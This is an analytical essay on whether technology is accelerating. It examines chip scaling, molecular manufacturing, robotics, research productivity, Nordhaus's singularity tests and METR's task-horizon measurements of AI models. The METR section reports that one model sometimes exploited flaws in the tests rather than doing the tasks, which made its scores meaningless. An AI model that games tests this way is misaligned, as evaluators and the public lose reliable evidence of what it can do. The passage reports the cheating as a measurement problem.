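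The size of atoms sets a firmer limit. Neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are about 0.24 nanometres apart, so a feature of 1.8 nanometres would be seven or eight atoms wide. Kurzweil's faster trend would reach the width of one atom around 2038. By 2003 Intel had already thinned the insulating layer under the transistor's gate to 1.2 nanometres, or about five layers of atoms, and electrons leaked through it. The company solved this problem in 2007 with a different material that worked in a thicker layer.

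Kurzweil's trend was about packing more into the same space, which depends on the distance between features. Someone defending him could cite chip layers less than 2 nanometres thick, which existed much earlier than he required, but those layers are thin in only one direction.

Flash memory also shows that a technology can improve after its features stop shrinking. Its makers reached a half-pitch of about 15 nanometres around 2014 and then switched to stacking memory cells vertically, with larger features. Samsung introduced a chip with 24 layers in 2013, and SK Hynix began mass-producing one with 321 layers in late 2024. The number of layers doubled about every three years. This supports Kurzweil's general idea that a new method replaces one that has reached its limits, although it refutes his forecast about size.

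His claim that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s is true only under a generous definition. Engineers usually apply the word to structures smaller than 100 nanometres. That includes chips, which are now in cars, washing machines and medical devices. Some medicines, catalysts, coatings and display screens also use particles of that size. But world chip sales were about $630 billion in 2024, or around 0.6% of world output, and semiconductor devices account for less than 5% of the patents in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*. Most buildings, vehicles, motors and tools still consist mainly of parts large enough to measure with a ruler.

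The spacing data fit the later part of an S-curve. They cannot show how far the curve has to go, because the last improvements depend on cost as much as on physics. They are also a weak guide to computing power, which grows through stacking and better design as well.

### Molecular manufacturing

Besides small transistors, Kurzweil's nanotechnology includes the "assemblers" that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986). These molecule-sized machines would build products, including copies of themselves, by placing reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. In Drexler's example, each machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so one machine would become about 69 billion (2^36) in ten hours.

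Assemblers that copied themselves would multiply exponentially until they ran out of materials or energy. Making useful amounts of material would still depend on this copying. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so one machine that placed a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble it.

The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers of this kind were impossible. He said their "fingers", being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the small space where a reaction takes place, and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design needed no such fingers because it would guide whole molecules into position, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein factories) do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can make only a limited range of materials. Biology shows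 that some molecular manufacturing is possible, but the exchange, published in 2003, did not settle whether machines could do the same with hard materials such as diamond.

The US National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems would reach, and recommended experiments to find out.

Researchers have since built several of the simpler parts. Chemists fold DNA into planned shapes with DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006. Physicists can place single atoms on a surface with the tip of a microscope, and in 2012 a team in Australia made a transistor from one phosphorus atom. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Britain presented a molecule that moved along a track and joined amino acids in a set order. The molecule took many hours to add each amino acid, whereas a bacterial ribosome adds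 more than ten per second.

These results show that people can control matter at the scale Drexler described. None of the devices copies itself or makes the parts for a better version of itself without a laboratory full of ordinary equipment. Molecular manufacturing has not completed the first of Ord's rounds of improvement, so there is no generation time to measure and no curve to fit. Past progress therefore gives no basis for predicting a date, and it cannot prove that growth would be slow once the first self-copying machine worked.

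### Robots sold and robots improved

Sales figures are the most complete data in robotics. According to *World Robotics 2025*, the yearly survey by the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, and 54% of these went to China. About 4.66 million were in use worldwide, roughly three times as many as ten years earlier. The number in use therefore doubled about every six years.

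Robot installations have stopped growing exponentially for now. They rose from about 221,000 in 2014 to 526,000 in 2021 and then stayed between 526,000 and 553,000 a year. The federation assumes that a robot works for 12 years, so if factories kept installing 542,000 a year, the stock would level off at 6.5 million, only 40% above its 2024 level. The federation expected installations to start growing again and to exceed 700,000 in 2028.

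None of this measures what a robot can do. In *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, Benson and Magee (2018) distinguish a technology's performance, which tends to improve exponentially, from its adoption, which follows an S-curve. They propose that adoption takes off when the new technology becomes about as good as the one it replaces. They tested this by comparing internet delivery of music and video with sending discs by post, and both cases supported it.

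Robot taxis may be a recent example of how a steady improvement in capability can produce a sudden rise in use. Waymo reported about 10,000 paid trips a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, so the number doubled about every five months. Its cars had become good enough to carry passengers without a human driver, and Waymo then added cars and cities. An observer could easily mistake this growth for accelerating technology, but the cars did not become 25 times as good at driving in those two years.

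Prices come closer to measuring progress. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels report in *Robots at Work* (2018) that the price of industrial robots in six rich countries fell by about half between 1990 and 2005, or by about 80% after adjusting for better quality. At the adjusted price, the same money bought five times as much in 2005 as in 1990, which corresponds to a K of 11% and a doubling time of six and a half years. That rate is below the median for Magee's 28 technologies and about a third of the rate for processors.

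*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) offers an explanation for such differences. In the model, inventors constantly combine existing ideas, which produces exponential growth. An idea improves a product only if it works with the parts around it, so a technology improves slowly when its parts strongly affect one another. Processors handle information, and engineers can often change one part without redesigning the rest. In a robot arm, which has to carry loads, a stronger motor is heavier and produces more heat, so the joint that holds it and the motor below it may also have to change.

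Cheaper computing therefore lowers the cost of robots less and less as other costs make up more of the total. If processors and motors each account for half the cost of a robot, and their costs fall at the rates in Magee's table, the total falls by 62% in the first decade. It falls by only 29% in the second, because almost all of the remaining cost is for motors.

Mass production could lower the cost of mechanical parts faster than those rates suggest. The Chinese company Unitree offered a small humanoid robot for $16,000 in 2024 and another for $5,900 in 2025. But the cheaper one was also smaller and simpler, so the two prices do not show how much the price of a comparable robot fell. The market for humanoids is still small. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, compared with more than half a million industrial robots a year.

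### What robots have learned to do

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. The main recent change is that robots have begun to learn tasks from examples. A neural network turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the plates in the sink" into movements of the robot's arms. Developers train it on recordings of people operating robots, often with pictures and text from the internet.

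In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots that used its π0.5 model to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. This was harder than the usual laboratory demonstration, where the robot has already seen the room and often the objects. Performance improved as the company added homes to the training data. With about 100 homes, the robots did about as well in a new home as robots that had trained there. The robots still made mistakes, such as failing to open an unfamiliar drawer.

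Practice can also make robots faster and more reliable. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported on π*0.6, a model that learns from its own attempts and from human corrections. It more than doubled successful completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso and folding laundry. The company chose the tasks and ran the tests itself.

Results were less encouraging in an independent comparison, the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation. The winning team scored 26%, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Simulated and real homes pose different difficulties, so this score cannot be compared directly with Physical Intelligence's results. The tasks required many steps in a row, and errors accumulate quickly. A robot that succeeds at each step 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 20-step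 task only 36% of the time.

The same arithmetic can produce sudden gains. At 99% per step, the robot would complete 82% of such tasks, and at 99.9% it would complete 98%. Cutting errors fivefold more than doubles the success rate, but cutting them another tenfold adds only 16 percentage points. The share of tasks completed over time would look like an S-curve even if the error rate fell exponentially throughout.

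A shortage of data may limit progress in robotics. Language models learned from text that people had already put on the internet, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI said it had collected 270,000 hours of recordings of people and robots handling objects, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. It reported that prediction errors fell as a power of the amount of data, which means that each halving of the error requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If that factor were ten, for example, the company would need 2.7 million hours for the first halving, which would take almost five years to reach at 10,000 hours a week.

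Robots in use could collect data for their successors, which would create the kind of feedback loop Kurzweil describes. Its strength depends on how much each additional hour of data improves the next robots and on how quickly companies can build and install more of them. Neither is likely to match the growth rate of computing automatically.

The stock of industrial robots grew roughly exponentially until the early 2020s, doubling about every six years, and their quality-adjusted price halved at about the same rate until 2005. Sales have been flat since 2021, which may be a pause or the top of an S-curve for programmed arms. Records of robot learning cover only a few years, and companies keep changing the tasks they test their robots on, so nobody can yet tell whether robot learning is improving exponentially or faster.

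## Why further progress takes more research

The improvement rates measured in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics don't show how much work went into achieving them. Suppose a chip company doubles the number of transistors on its chips every two years for four decades. If it has 1,000 engineers throughout, each doubling takes the same amount of work. If it grows from 1,000 engineers to 18,000, the transistor counts are the same, but a doubling now takes 18 times as much work as it did at the start, so progress will slow as soon as the company stops hiring.

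Economists separate the two cases by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research effort × research productivity

Research productivity is the percentage improvement per unit of research effort. If it halves while effort doubles, the growth rate does not change, so a graph of the technology's progress does not show the fall in productivity.

### Jones's equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones, who later modelled combinations as recipes, proposed an equation that includes the number of researchers:

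dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that scales the speed of progress. The exponent λ describes how much additional researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances. Like r, it reflects both better tools and the exhaustion of easy discoveries. If β is 0, these two effects cancel out and a fixed number of researchers achieves the same percentage improvement every year.

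With a fixed number of researchers, δL^λ is constant, and the equation becomes the power law with r = 1 − β. Any β above 0 makes r less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With these values, if the number of researchers stopped rising when technology was growing by 1.25% a year, technology would take 143 years to double and another 753 years to double again. If growth stayed at 1.25% a year, each doubling would take 55 years.

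If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology settles into exponential growth at the rate

g = λn/β

because at that rate the extra researchers exactly make up for the increasing difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth of research effort since 1930 at about 4% a year, which gives the 1.25% in the example. Kurzweil's model turns the same kind of effort, exponentially growing spending on computers, into a double exponential because it has no β.

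The number of researchers cannot outgrow the population forever. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) uses a model of this type, in which saving more or moving more people into research raises the level of technology, but growth continues in the long run only if the population grows. World population is growing by about 0.9% a year, so the formula gives long-run growth in technology of 0.28% a year.

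An asymptote is still possible if technology increases the number of researchers, either by feeding more people, as in Kremer's model, or by letting AI do research. If L is proportional to A^m, then r = 1 − β + λm. An asymptote requires r to be above 1, so m must be greater than β/λ. For the values above, β/λ is 3.2, so every doubling of technology would have to multiply the number of researchers by more than nine.

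### Falling research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research productivity in several fields. They calculated research effort by dividing research spending by the typical pay of highly educated workers, so that a pay rise would not look like an increase in effort. In medicine they counted scientific publications or clinical trials instead. Their measure for the whole economy is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

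| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 years |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 years |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 years |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 years |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | −5.7% | 12 years |
| Years of life saved from cancer, per publication | 1975–2006 | −0.6% | 116 years |
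| US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 years |

Chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 35% a year throughout the period, in line with Moore's law, but by the end doubling that number took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) roughly halved, so research productivity fell 41-fold. The United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep TFP growing at a constant rate.

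Some of the other results depend heavily on how Bloom and colleagues counted research effort. Cancer research became much less productive per clinical trial but hardly less productive per publication. The crop figures in the table include only research on seeds. When Bloom and colleagues added research on protecting crops, the productivity of cotton research rose by 1.3% a year.

Research productivity can fall even if discoveries have not become harder to make. If λ is 0.75 for chips too, 18 times as many researchers would make progress only 8.7 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. Duplication would then account for about a factor of two in the 18-fold fall, and greater difficulty would account for the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a formula in which discoveries do not get harder, but the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the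 number of researchers.

### Objections to the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result for chips depends on the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues assumed that each idea improves chips by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the same data show that researchers became about 64,000 times as productive, because the yearly increase in transistors per chip was more than a million times as large in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

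This is a good objection to the general claim that ideas are getting harder to find, but it does not help Kurzweil, because his forecast is about percentage growth. If improving chips by 35% a year now takes 18 times as many engineers as it once did, exponential growth has become harder to sustain, however many transistors those engineers add.

Guzey and colleagues also point out that Bloom and colleagues changed their definition for medicine, counting years of life expectancy gained instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy rises by a roughly constant number of years per decade. The medical results therefore measure how hard it is to sustain linear growth, and are not comparable with those for chips. Guzey and colleagues think crop yields and US TFP have also grown linearly since the mid-twentieth century. If so, the percentage growth rates of both were falling even as research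 effort rose, which is further from an asymptote than the steady exponential growth Bloom and colleagues used as their standard.

The figure of 18 is uncertain too. It counts all research by the main chip companies, and falls to 8 if only their semiconductor research is counted. Guzey and colleagues show that a few further assumptions, such as a decline in the average talent of chip researchers, could eliminate the fall in productivity. They offer this as an exercise and do not believe that the effort per doubling stayed constant.

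Their criticism of TFP is stronger. US TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. French and British TFP was lower in 2019 than in 2003. Recessions and bad management reduce TFP even when technology improves, and free services such as Wikipedia add little to it. TFP is therefore a poor guide to technological progress in any single decade, but mismeasurement would have to be enormous to explain a 41-fold fall in research productivity. Even if TFP growth in the 2000s was twice as fast as the statistics show, research productivity would still have fallen 20-fold.

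### Evidence from individual firms

*The Rising Returns to R&D*, a 2025 working paper from the Census Bureau, is one of two recent studies of US firms that question whether ideas have become scarcer. Using data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, it finds that a given increase in research raised firms' productivity by much more at the end of the period than at the beginning. It proposes that economic growth has still been slow because new technology becomes obsolete faster and rivalry between firms has intensified.

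Competition can make research more valuable to a firm than to the economy. If a company's new product earns $10 million a year, but $8 million of that comes from customers who leave its competitors, the research looks five times as valuable to the company as to the economy. The competitors then have to do their own research to win those customers back. Returns to individual firms can therefore rise while total progress slows.

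In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per unit of research increased. The link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the average patent has kept its value and that firms are not simply patenting smaller inventions. The part of firms' growth that patents do not explain did decline.

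If Fort and colleagues are right, β may be lower than Bloom and colleagues' figures imply, and the slowdown has other causes. But Fort and colleagues' results provide no evidence of acceleration. US productivity growth stayed roughly flat while research spending rose. Anyone who forecasts rising growth has to explain why that would change, whether the obstacle is a shortage of ideas or something that happens after people have them.

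### Counting innovations

Other researchers have tried to count innovations directly. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took 7,198 events from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he reported that innovation per person had peaked in 1873 and had fallen by 2005 to about seven important developments a year per billion people, the same as in 1600. He expected it to fall to the level of the early Middle Ages by 2024.

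Most of the decline in Huebner's measure comes from dividing by population. The world had about 12 times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person would mean about 12 times as many innovations a year in 2005. Most of the people added since 1873 lived in countries that did little research, so they increased the divisor but had little chance to add innovations. The measure could show that people have become less inventive on average, but a vertical asymptote concerns total innovation, which rose.

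John Smart, who studies accelerating change, replied that more and more innovation happens inside machines and software, where historians do not notice it. This is plausible, since a historian might list the first web browser but not the thousands of improvements that made later ones fast. But it makes the claim of acceleration hard to test, because any shortfall in recorded innovations could be explained by ones that historians missed. Modis, who also took part in the discussion, expects a slowdown, as Huebner does, but puts the peak much later, around the end of the twentieth century.

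Huebner's other series was US patents per person, which he said had peaked in 1915. The patent office granted about 430 patents per million Americans that year, and in 2019 American inventors alone received about 510 per million. Patent rules and business strategies have changed too much for this to prove that Americans became more inventive, but the decline in patents per person after 1915 was not permanent.

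Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk looked for changes in the kind of discoveries people make. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), they analysed 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million US patents. They assumed that a disruptive paper replaces the work it builds on, so later researchers cite it without citing its references. A paper's score is

CD = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

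where F is the number of later works that cite only the paper, B is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R is the number that cite only its references. Park and colleagues counted citations in the first five years. The score runs from −1, if everyone who cites the paper also cites its references, to 1, if nobody cites the references at all.

The average disruptiveness score of papers in the physical sciences fell from 0.36 in 1945 to about zero in 2010, and the average for patents fell similarly from 1980. However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers rose many times over. By this measure, a much larger research effort produced only about as many major discoveries as before.

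Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that data errors caused much of the decline. If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Such gaps are more common for old papers. If a fifth of the papers in an early year lack references and the rest average zero, the average for that year is 0.2 without any real disruption. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after allowing for the missing references. Papers also cite more sources than they used to, which raises the chance that a later work will cite one of those sources and so lowers the score. Until researchers agree on how to correct for these effects, the falling averages are weak evidence that science itself has become less disruptive.

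### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. They called this the "complexity brake". Their main example was the brain. They thought that software with human-level intelligence would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and that neuroscience was not advancing exponentially towards that understanding.

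In Jones's equation, the complexity brake raises β. A study of US patents by another economist, Benjamin Jones, supports the idea. He found that inventors in the late twentieth century were getting older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams, as one would expect if each generation had more to learn before it could contribute.

Kurzweil answered a week later in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. To counter Allen and Greaves's claim that software improves more slowly than hardware, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took one minute in 2003. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, and perhaps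 half of that concerns the brain. He concluded that most of the brain's complexity must come from repeating a limited number of patterns and from learning.

The planning problem shows that software can improve very quickly, although it is one favourable example and doesn't account for how many people worked on the algorithms. The genome argument is weaker because a short description can be extremely hard to discover. A 32-byte encryption key is almost a million times shorter than Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, yet nobody can find it by trying every possibility. Biologists also can't simply read from the genome how genes, cells and experience together produce a brain, so they have to work that out.

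Allen and Greaves were nevertheless wrong about the route to capable software. Language models learned to write programs and solve difficult mathematical problems from large amounts of text and practice, without a theory of human cognition. Engineers avoided the complexity brake here because they could build something useful without understanding the system they were imitating. This is harder in medicine, because a drug has to work in the body as it is. Kurzweil's reply therefore answers the objection for some technologies, but it does not explain why improving chips came to take 18 times as much effort, even though better computers were already helping at every step.

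### The slowest input

Even if one field keeps improving exponentially, the economy as a whole may not. Computers cannot replace food, and builders still have to pour concrete for a bridge however good the design software is. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are poor substitutes, so production needs some of both, while an elasticity above 1 lets producers replace most of the scarce input with the plentiful one.

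Suppose that research requires computing and laboratory work in equal measure, and that both start at a level of 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is

Y = 2/(1/C + 1/W)

where C is computing and W is laboratory work. The table shows what happens to output when computing improves and laboratory work stays the same, for this elasticity and two higher ones.

| Improvement in computing | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
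|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double, even if computing becomes infinitely fast. A tenfold improvement in computing achieves most of that gain, and a further hundred-thousandfold improvement adds almost nothing. To go further, researchers have to speed up the laboratory work, and output then grows only as fast as that work does. With an elasticity of 2, output rises without limit as computing gets faster.

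How much the growth of computing speeds up innovation in general therefore depends on how well computing can replace everything else.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) applied this reasoning to the US economy. He divided inputs into labour and "information capital", which includes computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, information capital receives a shrinking share of income, and growth slows towards the growth rate of labour. If the elasticity is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. Since it also produces more information capital, growth accelerates.

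In Nordhaus's example, labour is constant, information capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth rises sharply after about 70 years, and by year 80 even wages are rising by 200% a year, although workers receive only a tiny share of total income. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that the economy accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Output follows a double exponential in the final phase, so the model has no vertical asymptote. Nordhaus uses "singularity" for the time when the economy's growth rate exceeds 20% a year.

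He derived six tests from the model and applied them to data that mostly end in 2014 or 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Date if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | ambiguous | – |
| Productivity growth rising | negative | – |
| Capital's share of income rising | positive | around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | negative | – |
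| Information capital's share of all capital rising | positive | more than a century away |
| Unmeasured progress in computing speeding up other industries | negative | – |

The elasticity matters most, but estimates of it are close to 1 and too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. Productivity growth peaked in the 1950s, and total factor productivity grew by only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014. Nordhaus included the last test because some economists believed that statistics were missing the benefits of digital technology. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics show, industries that use them should have had unexplained jumps in productivity, but he found no broad increase of this kind.

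The two positive results are weak. Capital's share of income rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000, but rising house prices and measurement errors may explain part of the increase. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year only when capital receives about 80% of income. The share of information capital rose mainly because of software and other intellectual property, while the share of computers and related equipment fell.

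Nordhaus also examined whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest, which would speed up growth. Across 89 categories of US spending since 1929, the goods whose prices fell most tended to lose a little of their share. This slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. The share spent on telephones, internet services and other information technology rose, but those categories were too small to reverse the overall pattern.

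Nordhaus's two main indicators are roughly unchanged in newer figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Output per hour grew by about 2% a year from the end of 2019 to 2025, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947. Labour's share of income in non-farm businesses fell to about 54% in 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, which leaves 46% for capital and other income. If the share going to capital and other income rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, the pace Nordhaus measured after 2000, it will reach 80% in about 2097.

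Such extrapolations assume that machines will replace people gradually. Nordhaus gives the example of an aeroplane with two pilots. Removing one pilot doubles the number of flights per pilot, but removing both makes it infinite, because pilots no longer limit the number of flights. An elasticity estimated from decades when people did part of almost every job may be far too low for an economy where machines can do whole jobs. The tests would probably detect a slow approach to rapid growth decades in advance, but could give little warning if machines took over the last tasks within a few years.

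## Measured progress in AI and its use in AI research

Nordhaus's tests would give little warning before machines took over whole jobs, so forecasters also look at how much of a job AI can already do by itself. The research organisation METR measures this by the length of the tasks that AI systems complete. Some forecasters have fitted curves with a vertical asymptote to METR's results. The tasks resemble parts of AI research, so the results are also evidence about whether AI could speed up its own development.

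### METR's time horizon

METR defines the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, specialists in software, machine learning and computer security attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then try each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each system it fits the curve

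p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the system's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

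A time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a system can work unattended. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. Among tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third and never completed another third, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

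In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated how quickly the 50% horizon doubles.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first figure in the last column uses the old results for models from before 2023. Both columns show faster growth in recent years, but the change of tasks made the acceleration look stronger. The change lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, so the measured growth between them became faster. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

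In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Its software had penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were all slightly too shallow. The correction shortened recent 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR's analysis of Opus 4.6 shows how sensitive the remaining estimates are. If the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to nine, despite the better performance. Perfect results on short tasks make the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Without the tasks METR had published, the horizon would fall to 7 hours 11 minutes. Errors in the human completion times may have inflated the horizons of leading models by a further 30% or so. METR considers the choice of tasks more important than any of these, since it often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor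 of two in either direction.

Horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because the collection contains too few tasks of that length, only five by The Decoder's count. When a system passes most of the longest tasks, METR can no longer tell from the data at what task length its success rate would fall to one half. METR added this warning in May 2026, when it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR (2026) had already reported that even the enlarged collection was nearly saturated and that longer tasks were needed.

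Cheating has since become a problem too. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the task. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discards them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The 95% range for the 71-hour estimate is 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement, so its series effectively ends in spring 2026.

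Critics also doubt how well the tasks represent real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls them contrived and objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that AI does worse on messier ones. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the method's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the results are. These weaknesses affect the level of the curve more than its direction, because the rise from minutes to hours in three years is far larger than any error METR has found.

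### The same progress on different scales

Whether AI progress looks exponential depends on what the vertical axis measures. The table shows METR's horizons for six models in three ways. The last column applies METR's formula to a task that takes a person 15 minutes, with β set to 0.6 for every model. That value roughly matches the two horizons of Opus 4.6, and METR found that using the same slope for all models best predicted results on unseen tasks.

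| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Doublings above one minute | Predicted success on 15-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.8 | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 5.9 | 70% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 6.9 | 78% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 7.7 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 8.3 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 minutes | 9.5 | 91% |

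In minutes, progress is explosive, and the last model adds more than the first five together. In doublings it is close to a straight line from 2025 onwards, though steeper than between 2023 and 2025. On the percentage scale it levels off. The four doublings from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet add 40 percentage points, while the next three and a half add only 21. (All but the last horizon date from before the March correction, which would lower the most recent of them slightly.)

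Test scores cannot exceed 100%, so shrinking percentage-point gains can mislead sceptics about the pace of progress. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that AI research has run into diminishing returns, because yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But a gain of 16.1 points from 44% removes 29% of a model's errors, and a gain of 3.6 points from 88% removes 30%. The rise in spending is better evidence of diminishing returns, as it was for computer chips.

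In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives chess as another example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong has twice the odds of winning. On that measure, the same programs improved exponentially. Both descriptions are equally correct, so the claim that AI is improving exponentially means little without a stated scale.

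The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works much like Elo. It combines models' scores on about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, by estimating how difficult each test is and how capable each model is. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's horizon shows a similar change, growing about 40% faster from October 2024.

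The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI reports that since the first of these came out in September 2024, the frontier of the index has advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. At those rates, each doubling of METR's horizon corresponds to roughly 3.4 points on the index, so linear growth in the index and exponential growth in the horizon describe the same progress. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before testing for acceleration, so that steady exponential growth does not count as acceleration.

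A different definition of the time horizon can give a very different result. The online post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which AI and METR's human testers, who also fail more often on longer tasks, have equal success rates. For Claude Opus 4.5 this gives about 845,000 years. If better-motivated people did twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The two success curves are so similar that a small shift in either greatly changes where they cross. The estimated date at which AI matches people is much more stable, moving only from early to late 2026.

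### Which curves fit the record

METR fitted an exponential curve to its first results in March 2025 and found that it fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected a logistic curve because growth showed no sign of slowing, and without slowing the data barely determine where such a curve would level off.

Models released since then have exceeded the exponential forecast. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every 196 days gives 3.4 hours in February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, three and a half times the forecast. With only the published tasks removed, its horizon would still have been twice the forecast. Over that year the horizon grew exponentially or faster, and it outpaced the rate METR had measured for 2019 to 2025.

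#### Doublings that get shorter

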